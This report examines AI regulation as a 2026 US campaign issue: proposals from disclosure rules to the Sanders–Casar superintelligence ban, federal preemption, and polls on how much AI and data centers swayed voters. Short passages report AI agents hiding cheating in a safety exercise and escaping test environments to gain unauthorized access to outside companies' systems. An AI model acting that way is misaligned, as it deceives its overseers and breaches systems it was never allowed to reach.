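# AI Regulation at the Ballot Box: Election Campaigns and Referendums as Tests of Public Support

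## What voters are being asked to decide about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of election campaigns in the United States in 2026. Candidates promised to restrict it, and political committees spent money to support or oppose them. On 3 November, voters in 41 local contests decided questions about data centers, the buildings that house the computers that run AI systems. Democrats won both houses of Congress that day, and most people who voted on data centers voted against them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

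Polls had already found widespread public worry about AI. But worried people may vote on other grounds, and people who vote against a data center or for a candidate critical of AI may not support any particular law. It is therefore unclear how much elections and referendums reveal about support for restricting AI, and for which restrictions. This is partly because "regulating AI" has covered everything from disclosure rules to a permanent ban with prison terms, and different levels of government would have to enact these measures.

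### From disclosure rules to a ban

The mildest proposals leave companies free to build what they like. Transparency rules require a developer to publish how it handles risks and to report serious accidents. Child-safety rules govern products that minors use, such as chatbots. State legislatures have passed laws of both kinds, and Congress could do the same nationally. One federal attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Obernolte, a California Republican. It deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large amounts of computing power. The draft also provides for "independent verification organizations", or outside auditors.

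Audits and liability rules are more demanding. An auditor checks a company's claims before anything goes wrong, while a liability rule lets injured people sue afterwards, which gives the developer a reason to be careful in advance. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. California already has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September to speed it up, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A tougher federal scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the Department of Energy run classified tests in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Violators would be fined at least $1 million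 a day, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket.

With a licensing agency, the company needs permission first. A bill in the 2023–2024 U.S. Congress proposed an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. But President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An order he signed in June 2026 set up a process for companies to show models to the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary. A state could try to license AI sold within its borders, but an agency covering the whole industry would need an act of Congress.

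A data center moratorium differs a little from the other options on this scale because it temporarily stops the approval or construction of buildings without restricting AI research. A company can keep training models in the centers it already has, or build in the next county. Towns and counties can often enact a moratorium through their ordinary land-use powers, which they can't do with any other option on the list. States and Congress can enact one too. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March, would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would cover any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses high-performance server racks or liquid cooling.

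The two strictest options would restrict AI development itself. An AI pause would temporarily halt development above some level of capability or computing power, usually until a stated condition is met. A ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks, has no end date in its strict form. A state could forbid large training runs on its own territory, but companies could move them elsewhere, so in practice both measures would have to come from Congress, and binding anyone abroad would require a treaty.

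Campaigners conflate these options, sometimes deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes a bill about data centers, yet it quotes two appeals about AI development itself. One is a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. The other is a later statement in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". That prohibition is conditional, so even people who say they want to "ban superintelligence" may mean different things.

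### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching proposal of the campaign season combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing agency. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

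Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The wording was broader three weeks earlier, when the one-page summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A machine that only equalled people in many fields, which is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence, fell under the earlier wording but need not fall under the later one. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as copied by the Emerging Technology Observatory, has a third definition,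 a list of characteristics, all of which a system must have.

The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, generally those trained using at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days. The head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not already released.

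The pause would have no fixed end date, and would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Its length would depend on how fast Congress funded the department, the president filled it and its officials wrote the rules. A government hostile to AI companies could make the pause last for years, while a friendly one could presumably shorten it.

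After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a dangerous system altered, disabled or taken off the internet.

Casar pointed out that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This part could affect AI systems sooner than the ban in the title. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which seems right. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent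 AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during a safety exercise that summer, and a strict regulator might well consider that a capacity to deceive.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill was unlikely to pass in a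 Republican Congress and was still in committee after the election.

### National rules or state rules

People disagree about how strict AI rules should be and who may write them. The latter dispute is about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year bar on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. CBN's *'AI Is a Different Beast. It's Not Human'* collected the arguments while the Senate was considering it. Speaker Mike Johnson said that rigid regulation could stifle innovation in a race with China. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, complained that separate state demands would create an uneven playing field and said he preferred federal or even international legislation. But 260 state lawmakers from both parties asked Congress to drop the bar. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible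 Innovation, a group that led the opposition, pointed out that the bar would also void state laws on consumer transparency and children's online safety, and would keep states from responding to any new dangers that appeared over the decade.

The Senate removed the bar. In September 2025, supporters proposed a temporary version, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (Congress Docket, 2025). On 20 November, they made a last-minute attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which LawAI describes in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). In March 2026, the White House published its own framework, arguing that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". The New American, a conservative magazine that opposes the plan, reprinted the passage.

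Preemption can come with strong federal rules. Blackburn's draft combines a national standard with a duty of care, and Sanders and Casar also want the federal government in charge. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in 2025 that nobody proposed to override fifty states "with nothing". Opponents worry that Congress could void the state laws first and then be slow to replace them. Guthrie said in September 2026 that a bipartisan bill might not come until 2027.

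This limits what a state vote can achieve. Congress could cancel a law on AI models that voters had passed. According to LawAI, if Congress spared "generally applicable" state laws, meaning those not specifically about AI, it could take some years and several court cases to learn which laws had survived.

### The arguments on each side

Supporters of restriction cite the industry's own warnings. Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more powerful. Casar points out that executives have signed statements putting AI in the same class of danger as nuclear weapons, which the country created a federal agency to oversee. He adds that no other industry is allowed to set safety limits according to its own appetite for risk. Some employees agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed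 the bill, arguing that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Opponents' first reply concerns China. At a Washington conference in September, Guthrie called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to expect Beijing to follow an American halt, MeriTalk reported. Casar answered at the same event that there is no prize for winning a race towards a cliff. He also claimed that a pause would slow China down, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. That is plausible, but it depends on how much those developers need *new* American models, since the ones already released would remain available.

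The underlying disagreement is about who stops first. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said something similar in February. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites both remarks as evidence for restriction, but they support a joint pause. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the United States would pause at once and negotiate afterwards.

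A halt might also delay AI's benefits. Casar says that his bill would not stop all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. But if those breakthroughs need the most advanced systems, a pause would make patients wait longer for them. A man who said he had terminal lung cancer pleaded this case to a congresswoman who had called for the ban. Trump objects that the government already has enough authority over AI companies and that more rules would help China. Others share the sponsors' fear but doubt the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

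### The ways to put AI to a vote

The United States has no national referendum, so Americans cannot vote directly on a federal pause or ban. They can influence one only through the people they elect. States and localities offer more ways to ask the public, though not every place has all of them:

- In a candidate election, voters choose a person, who then decides about AI along with everything else.
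- An initiative is a proposed law or constitutional change that citizens put on the ballot by petition.
- In a popular referendum, petitioners force a vote on whether a measure that a legislature or council has already passed takes effect.
- With a referral, the legislature or council itself sends a measure to the voters.
- An advisory question asks for the voters' opinion, and the result binds nobody.
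- A petition is a collection of signatures, which may be a legal step towards a ballot question or merely a request to officials.
- A citizens' assembly brings together residents chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, usually without power to enact them.

### July to September 2026

A run of accidents pushed AI into the campaign. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during outside evaluations, and Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test. In September Amodei called on developers to pace their advances, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed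 him. A bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills. On 14 September Trump rejected these appeals, called the warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Eight days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. The next day Sanders and Casar said their bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back Congress in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

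## How much AI counts when people choose a candidate

Most Republicans who voted in November 2026 opposed a new data center in their area, but most of them voted for Republican candidates anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) puts Republican opposition at 62%. Trump, the leader of their party, had strongly supported construction, but other things decided these voters' choice of candidate.

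Political scientists call the weight an issue carries in a person's choice its salience, and they distinguish it from the person's position on the issue. In a simple model, a voter scores how much better one candidate is on each issue, multiplies each score by the issue's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a voter prefers the Democrat on AI by 5 points and the Republican on immigration by 2, but gives immigration four times the weight. The Republican then wins by 8 to 5. A poll on restricting AI would count this voter as a supporter, even though they would vote against the Democrat who promised the restriction. If both candidates take the same position on an issue, it doesn't affect the choice, however much the voter cares about it, because the difference between the candidates is zero.

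In *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), the political psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that most people attach great personal importance to only a few issues. The people who care intensely about an issue make up its "issue public". Their opinions on it are more stable than other people's and do more to shape which candidate they prefer. Everybody else may answer a pollster's question about it sincerely and then vote on something else. So to judge whether a promise to restrict AI will win votes, a candidate needs to know how large the issue public for AI is and which way it leans, much more than the size of the overall majority for restriction.

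American pollsters have asked people since the 1930s to name the most important problem facing the country, and researchers have often used the answers to measure salience. Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the answers reflect both how much people care about an issue and how badly they think it is going. People presumably care about their jobs as much in a boom as in a slump, but fewer name unemployment in a boom. The question may therefore miss part of the issue public for AI, because many of the harms that people fear have not happened yet. Somebody who would never vote for an opponent of AI regulation could still name inflation as the most important problem, because prices are already high and superintelligence doesn't exist.

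### Rating every issue or picking one

The largest body of data on the 2026 vote is the exit poll, a single survey that several news organizations publish under their own names. SSRS (2025), which runs the survey, says that ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News, NBC and the Associated Press (AP) all relied on its Voter Poll in 2025. They were to share it again in 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 United States elections*. Edwards-Levy (2025) explains in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that the survey combines interviews at polling places with thousands of interviews from before election day, and that the pollsters later adjust the numbers to match the official results. The AP's 2026 edition covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). With so many respondents, question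 wording affects the results much more than chance does. Because the news organizations share one survey, an NBC figure and a matching AP figure are probably the same measurement and shouldn't count as two.

Voters rated several issues separately by how big a factor each was in their vote for Congress. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% called data centers a crucial factor and another 33% called them a major one, citing NBC's edition of the survey. Lundry gives the same figures, which total 56%, and reports that government corruption was crucial or major for 90% of voters, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. The CBS News (2026) results page also puts corruption and the cost of living at roughly nine in ten.

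A poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, seemed to contradict this a week later. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). October polls had found much the same. In a TrueDot.ai survey, 3% of registered voters named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. NBC's October poll also found 3%, and a New York Times/Siena poll found less than 1%.

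Both kinds of result can be true, because people who rate issues one by one can call as many of them crucial as they like. The five exit-poll shares above add up to 382%, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major. When people can pick only one issue, the shares can't add up to more than 100%. A voter who considers corruption, living costs and AI all crucial counts toward three of the exit poll's totals but only one of Cygnal's, and usually that one won't be AI. If 23% call AI crucial and 1% put it first, roughly one in 23 of those who call it crucial would put it first. With the 3% from TrueDot and NBC, it would be about one in eight. These ratios are rough, since the polls had different samples and questions.

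Asking voters to pick one issue can make an issue look less important than it is, because the result depends on what else is on the list. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN's exit-poll answers as 39% for the economy, 32% for democracy, 14% for immigration, 8% for health care, 4% for foreign policy and 3% for crime. These add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option, and its absence from CNN's ranking is not evidence of how much it mattered to voters.

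A subtler problem is that the answer options overlap. Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, and a voter with that worry has to choose between "data centers" and "cost of living". Christian Britschgi argued in the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the vote that this made the 3% in NBC's October poll misleadingly low. He thought anger about data centers was adding to the broader anger about prices, and that 2026 had been "the data center election after all". Lundry sees the same overlap but concludes that 2026 was an affordability election, in which data centers were the part that voters could see and vote against.

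The two writers mostly agree on the facts but disagree about which issue deserves the credit, and that disagreement matters for AI policy. If Lundry is right, a company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power supply, without any restriction on AI. His reading fits the polling better. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10% chose data centers, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs.

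The rating format has the opposite fault, and an experiment by TrueDot gives some idea of its size. The firm randomly split its 1,952 respondents into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Of everyone in the second half, 33% said they had been influenced. The 24-point gap is much larger than the roughly four points that chance could produce with nearly a thousand people in each half.

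OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number. But a sponsor can't easily bias a comparison between two random halves, and the result is plausible because people asked how much an issue mattered tend to say it mattered at least somewhat. The exit-poll question resembles the one TrueDot asked the first half. If asking a yes-or-no question first reduced the exit poll's 56% by the same proportion, the figure would be about a third of voters. That is only a guess, since the questions were not identical, but 56% probably overstates how many people weighed the issue when they voted.

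It's also unclear what those voters were rating. Lundry describes NBC's item as "AI and data centers" and the AP's, which about one in four voters called crucial, as "AI data centers". Someone who wants a quiet neighborhood and someone who fears superintelligence could both have said "crucial", so the answers don't show how many voters had AI itself in mind, let alone a law about it.

The state figures suggest that voters' answers partly reflect a general mood rather than the effect of campaigns. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major issue. Ohio had about half of the local contests on data centers and a Senate race in which they were a main subject. If such campaigns made the issue much more important to voters, Ohio would likely stand out, but its figure was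 one point below the national figure.

AI had little influence on how people voted, but they still cared about it. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning, and respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers, Mills reports. A voter can choose a candidate because of living costs and still expect that candidate to restrain the AI industry. This gives elected officials less incentive to act than a threat to vote on the issue would, but it suggests that few voters would punish them for acting.

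### Whether AI does more harm than good

Campaigners often cite another kind of poll, which asks whether AI is good or bad for society. Three surveys in 2026 arrived at the same majority with different questions:

- NBC asked 1,000 registered voters in early March whether AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) gives the result as 57% to 34%.
- ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked in the fall whether AI was good or bad for society. It was 57% bad and 42% good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.
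- In CNN's edition of the November exit poll, 57% reportedly expected AI to harm society and 24% expected it to help.

The negative share barely changed from poll to poll, but its lead was 23 points in NBC's poll, 15 in ABC's and 33 in CNN's. The leads probably differ mainly because the polls offered different answers. Only 1% of ABC's respondents took neither side, which suggests that they had no middle option, whereas 19% of CNN's gave some other answer. An advocate who counted only people who chose a side could raise CNN's negative share from 57% to 70%. The exit poll's state results were similar to its national one. According to the Cato Institute, 58% of respondents in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi thought AI would hurt society.

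Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April Fox News poll in which 30% of voters said AI hurt their own lives, 26% said it helped and 43% said it made no difference. The ABC poll didn't offer that last option, and 49% said AI was bad for them personally while 50% said it was good. The polls were taken months apart and one sampled only registered voters, so the comparison is loose. Still, many of the people who answered "bad" in the ABC poll might well have chosen "no difference" if they could.

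How strongly people feel is a better guide to the size of an issue public. In the ABC poll, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Nearly all the people with the most intense views are therefore negative about AI, which is an advantage for candidates who favor restriction. But 17% is far below 57%, and even these people did not say they would base their vote on AI.

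### AI's rank among issues from 2025 to 2026

AI hardly figured in voter surveys in November 2025. The AP interviewed more than 17,000 voters in New Jersey, Virginia, California and New York City. *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (AP, 2025) lists their leading concerns as the economy, taxes, health care, immigration, education and crime. The day after the election, Goldman (2025) argued in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* that data centers had mattered in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, but no exit poll yet showed whether they had affected anyone's vote.

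Opposition to data centers then grew much faster than their rank among voters' priorities. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports a July survey that found the growing opposition and also asked likely voters for their top issue. Threats to democracy came first with 28%, followed by the economy with 27%, immigration with 16% and health care with 13%, which left 16% for every other subject. Democracy had gained ten points since June and overtaken the economy, which had lost eleven. People are unlikely to have changed their basic concerns so much in a month, so this looks like Wlezien's problem, with the answers following events. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) appeared in the same month.

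In August, Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) listed data centers among the forces shaping the electorate, along with turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration. Three months later, the firm's respondents put AI last. Both can be true if data centers mattered mainly as a symbol of something else. TrueDot's survey gives this some support, since 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, while 23% cited the facilities themselves.

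By the fall, Gallup ranked AI and data centers 10th of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change, according to the Cato Institute. The topic was also second to last in TrueDot's longer list. Inflation had led YouGov's tracking since 2022, and on the eve of the election it was 19 points ahead of jobs and the economy. Pollsters used different lists at different times, so these ranks don't form a proper series, but it's fairly clear that within a year AI went from hardly appearing in the published rankings to placing near the bottom of them. Britschgi notes in Reason that even 3% is a lot for data centers, which nobody would have named in 2024. That is fair, and Krosnick's issue publics are usually small, but a group of this size can decide only close races.

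### How many votes AI could have moved

Voters who called AI crucial reportedly chose Democrats over Republicans by 66% to 31%, a lead of 35 points. Since they made up 23% of the electorate, they contributed about 8 points (0.23 × 35) to the Democrats' national margin. This calculation doesn't show that AI caused them to vote Democratic. Most of them may have been Democrats who were unhappy with Trump, living costs and AI, and who would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned AI during the campaign. Some may also have called the issue crucial because their party's candidates kept talking about it.

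To measure AI's effect on a race, one would need to know how many of the 23% of voters who call it crucial would otherwise have voted differently. Suppose AI led 2% of them to switch from the Republican to the Democrat. They would make up 0.46% of the electorate (0.23 × 2%), and the margin would move by about 0.9 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. In a race with a million voters, 230,000 would call AI crucial, 4,600 would switch, and the Democrat's lead would grow by 9,200 votes. If those 4,600 stayed home instead, the lead would grow by only 4,600.

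The 2% in the example is possible, but a much higher figure would need good evidence. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) estimates that 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat in 2026, compared with 5% in 2024, and that more of the Republicans' 2024 voters than the Democrats' stayed home. If Republicans are a little under half of the electorate, that one-point increase is a little under 0.5% of all voters, or about as many people as the 4,600 per million in the example. AI would therefore have to explain nearly the whole increase, although Republicans could also have crossed over because of prices, the war or Trump. The estimate is shaky, since people misremember how they voted last time, and it leaves out independents, 78% of whom opposed a data center in their community.

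In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after advertising that tied Husted to data centers. If 23% of Ohio's voters called AI crucial, the same share as nationally, about 11% of that group would have had to switch from Husted to Brown for the issue to account for the whole margin. That seems unlikely. In a race decided by half a point, though, it would have been enough for 2% of the group to switch.

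Opposition to Trump is the obvious rival explanation for the Democrats' victory. According to Boston 25 News, about four in ten voters told the AP that they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to him, and just under two in ten wanted it to express support. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump".

The best evidence that data centers mattered beyond party loyalty comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that opponents of data centers favored the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. Democrats are more likely to be opponents in the first place, which could explain the gap, but opposition was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics.

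This finding is only a correlation. Two independents with the same ideology can differ in how much they dislike Trump, and the one who dislikes him more may oppose data centers because he championed them. The survey also measured whether people opposed data centers, as most Americans did, but not how much that opposition affected their choice of candidate. Researchers could estimate this effect better by interviewing the same people before and after a candidate took a position on AI, or by showing people hypothetical candidates with randomly assigned positions on AI.

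Even a good estimate of switched votes would miss part of the issue's influence. In Reason, Britschgi argues that data centers gave the Democrats little advantage because Republicans turned against data centers too. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced before the election that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers, Nazzaro and Frazin report. Once both candidates promise a halt, even a voter who cares about nothing else has little reason to prefer one of them, and an exit poll can't detect the issue's influence. The argument is reasonable but hard to test with election results, since it would explain either a large Democratic advantage among opponents of data centers or none. Abbott's change of position is better evidence, because he presumably expected his old position to lose him votes.

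## Which concerns about AI move voters

In the August survey that linked opposition to data centers with voting Democratic, researchers also asked the 1,000 respondents to explain their views in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities, according to the researchers' article, which Talking Points Memo republished. The most common reason was harm to the environment, which 28% of respondents mentioned. Another 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise; 13% distrusted AI or its industry; and 10% mentioned utility costs.

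Polls that offer a list of worries make utility costs look far more important. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion* cites a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% worried that data centers would raise electricity costs. A list reminds people of worries they might not have thought of, and agreeing takes no effort, so it measures how many people accept a complaint once they hear it. An open-ended question shows which complaints people already have in mind, but it understates how many share each one, because someone who writes about water may also resent their electricity bill without mentioning it.

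Open-ended answers also help separate worries about AI from worries about data centers. Distrust of AI or its industry, cited by 13%, was the only common reason that a quieter, cleaner data center wouldn't address. One of these respondents wanted AI to be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". Even if all of them opposed data centers, they would be only a fifth of opponents (13 out of 65). People give quite different answers when asked about AI itself. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation.

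Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued after the election that anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centers, Mills reports. That may be true of some people who cite only water as a concern. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) suggests that anxiety about AI didn't cause the recent growth in opposition. Between its spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If fear of AI had caused the rise, that share would presumably have grown too.

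### Electricity, water and noise

Many Americans strongly oppose local data centers. In a March Gallup poll, 48% strongly opposed having one in their area, and opposition was much greater than to nuclear power plants, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes polling by the news site Heatmap in which strong support for a local data center fell to 4% by August, from 13% a year earlier. Among rural voters, opponents outnumbered supporters by 63 points.

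It's less clear which local concern matters most. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* compared the issues in pairs, and voters picked utility costs in 64% of the match-ups. But in April 2026, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, reported that the effect on community life mattered more to many Americans. Both can be right, since someone may consider bills the larger public problem but judge a data center next door by how it would affect their own life. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, opponents in both parties most often wrote about water, resources and the environment, while supporters wrote about jobs, community and the future.

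According to Caltech, data center operators concede that worries about electricity are justified but call those about water overblown. If people believed it, better information might therefore weaken the objection about water, which is one of the most common. Support also depends heavily on the power source. In Climate Power's research, voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those that run on fossil fuels by 16. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and so had an interest in this result, but a gap of 41 points is hard to dismiss. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June memo for Climate Power, calls voters' views "deeply fluid".

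Electricity bills are the local concern most likely to change votes, because most voters already consider the cost of living when they choose a candidate. In February, *The State of Play on Energy Costs and Energy Affordability* (2026), by the Democratic pollsters GBAO, GSG, Hart Research and Workbench Strategy, ranked electricity bills with groceries, housing and health care as a top cost issue. In a Hart Research poll that Climate Power published after the election, voters blamed data centers for rising energy prices more than they blamed oil and gas companies or Trump, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But many of these voters may have intended to vote Democratic anyway, so blaming data centers may not have changed their votes.

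### Jobs

When people think about AI in general, they worry far more about jobs and data privacy than about electric bills or water. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January. More expected harm than benefit in all four areas, by 50 percentage points for data privacy and 49 for the number of jobs in the country, but only 20 for their own electric bill and 9 for drinking water. Similarly, in an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation.

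Concern that AI will take jobs has grown slowly, reaching 77% of registered voters in December 2025, up nine points from June 2023 (Napolitan News Service, 2025). People worry more about others' jobs than about their own or their relatives'. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year.

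Even the 56% is probably too high, because only 52% of the same respondents were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason. The 52% should already include everyone worried about losing a job to AI, so it should be the larger number. Mentioning AI apparently led some people to report a worry they otherwise wouldn't have.

Young adults have mixed views of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs, and Annenberg found opposition to local data centers highest among younger adults. But in Blue Rose's survey, optimists about AI's development outnumbered pessimists by 11 points among people under 35, while pessimists led by 3 among those over 65. Perhaps many young people like using AI but still fear for their careers. Mills reports that younger union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, an adviser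 to Democratic campaigns, that they worried about the careers they were just beginning. By party, Democrats worry most about employment, while Republicans expect more good from AI, according to Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026).

However, fear for jobs doesn't lead most people to want restrictions on AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from job losses, 54% wanted it to make sure there were new jobs and 17% wanted direct payments. A candidate could promise either without proposing to regulate AI developers.

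### Children and the industry's reputation

Nearly all voters are concerned about children. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 93% of voters, and 95% of Republicans, were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI-generated content. The sponsor was campaigning against a ban on state AI laws, but few parents would answer this question differently if someone else asked it. Such broad agreement helps pass laws but is less useful for winning elections, unless one candidate opposes a specific child-safety law.

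Distrust of AI companies is almost as widespread, and it varies more by party. In November 2025, 70% of likely voters distrusted them to give safety enough priority, including 78% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans, according to Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). Reassurance does little to help, since 67% of respondents in Blue Rose's survey distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses.

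Cygnal's Brent Buchanan heard the same attitude in focus groups. Participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centers power GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine, Mills reports. This matters for campaigns because a company that people distrust will struggle to correct even a false claim about its water use. None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of distrust on votes.

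### Loss of control and extinction

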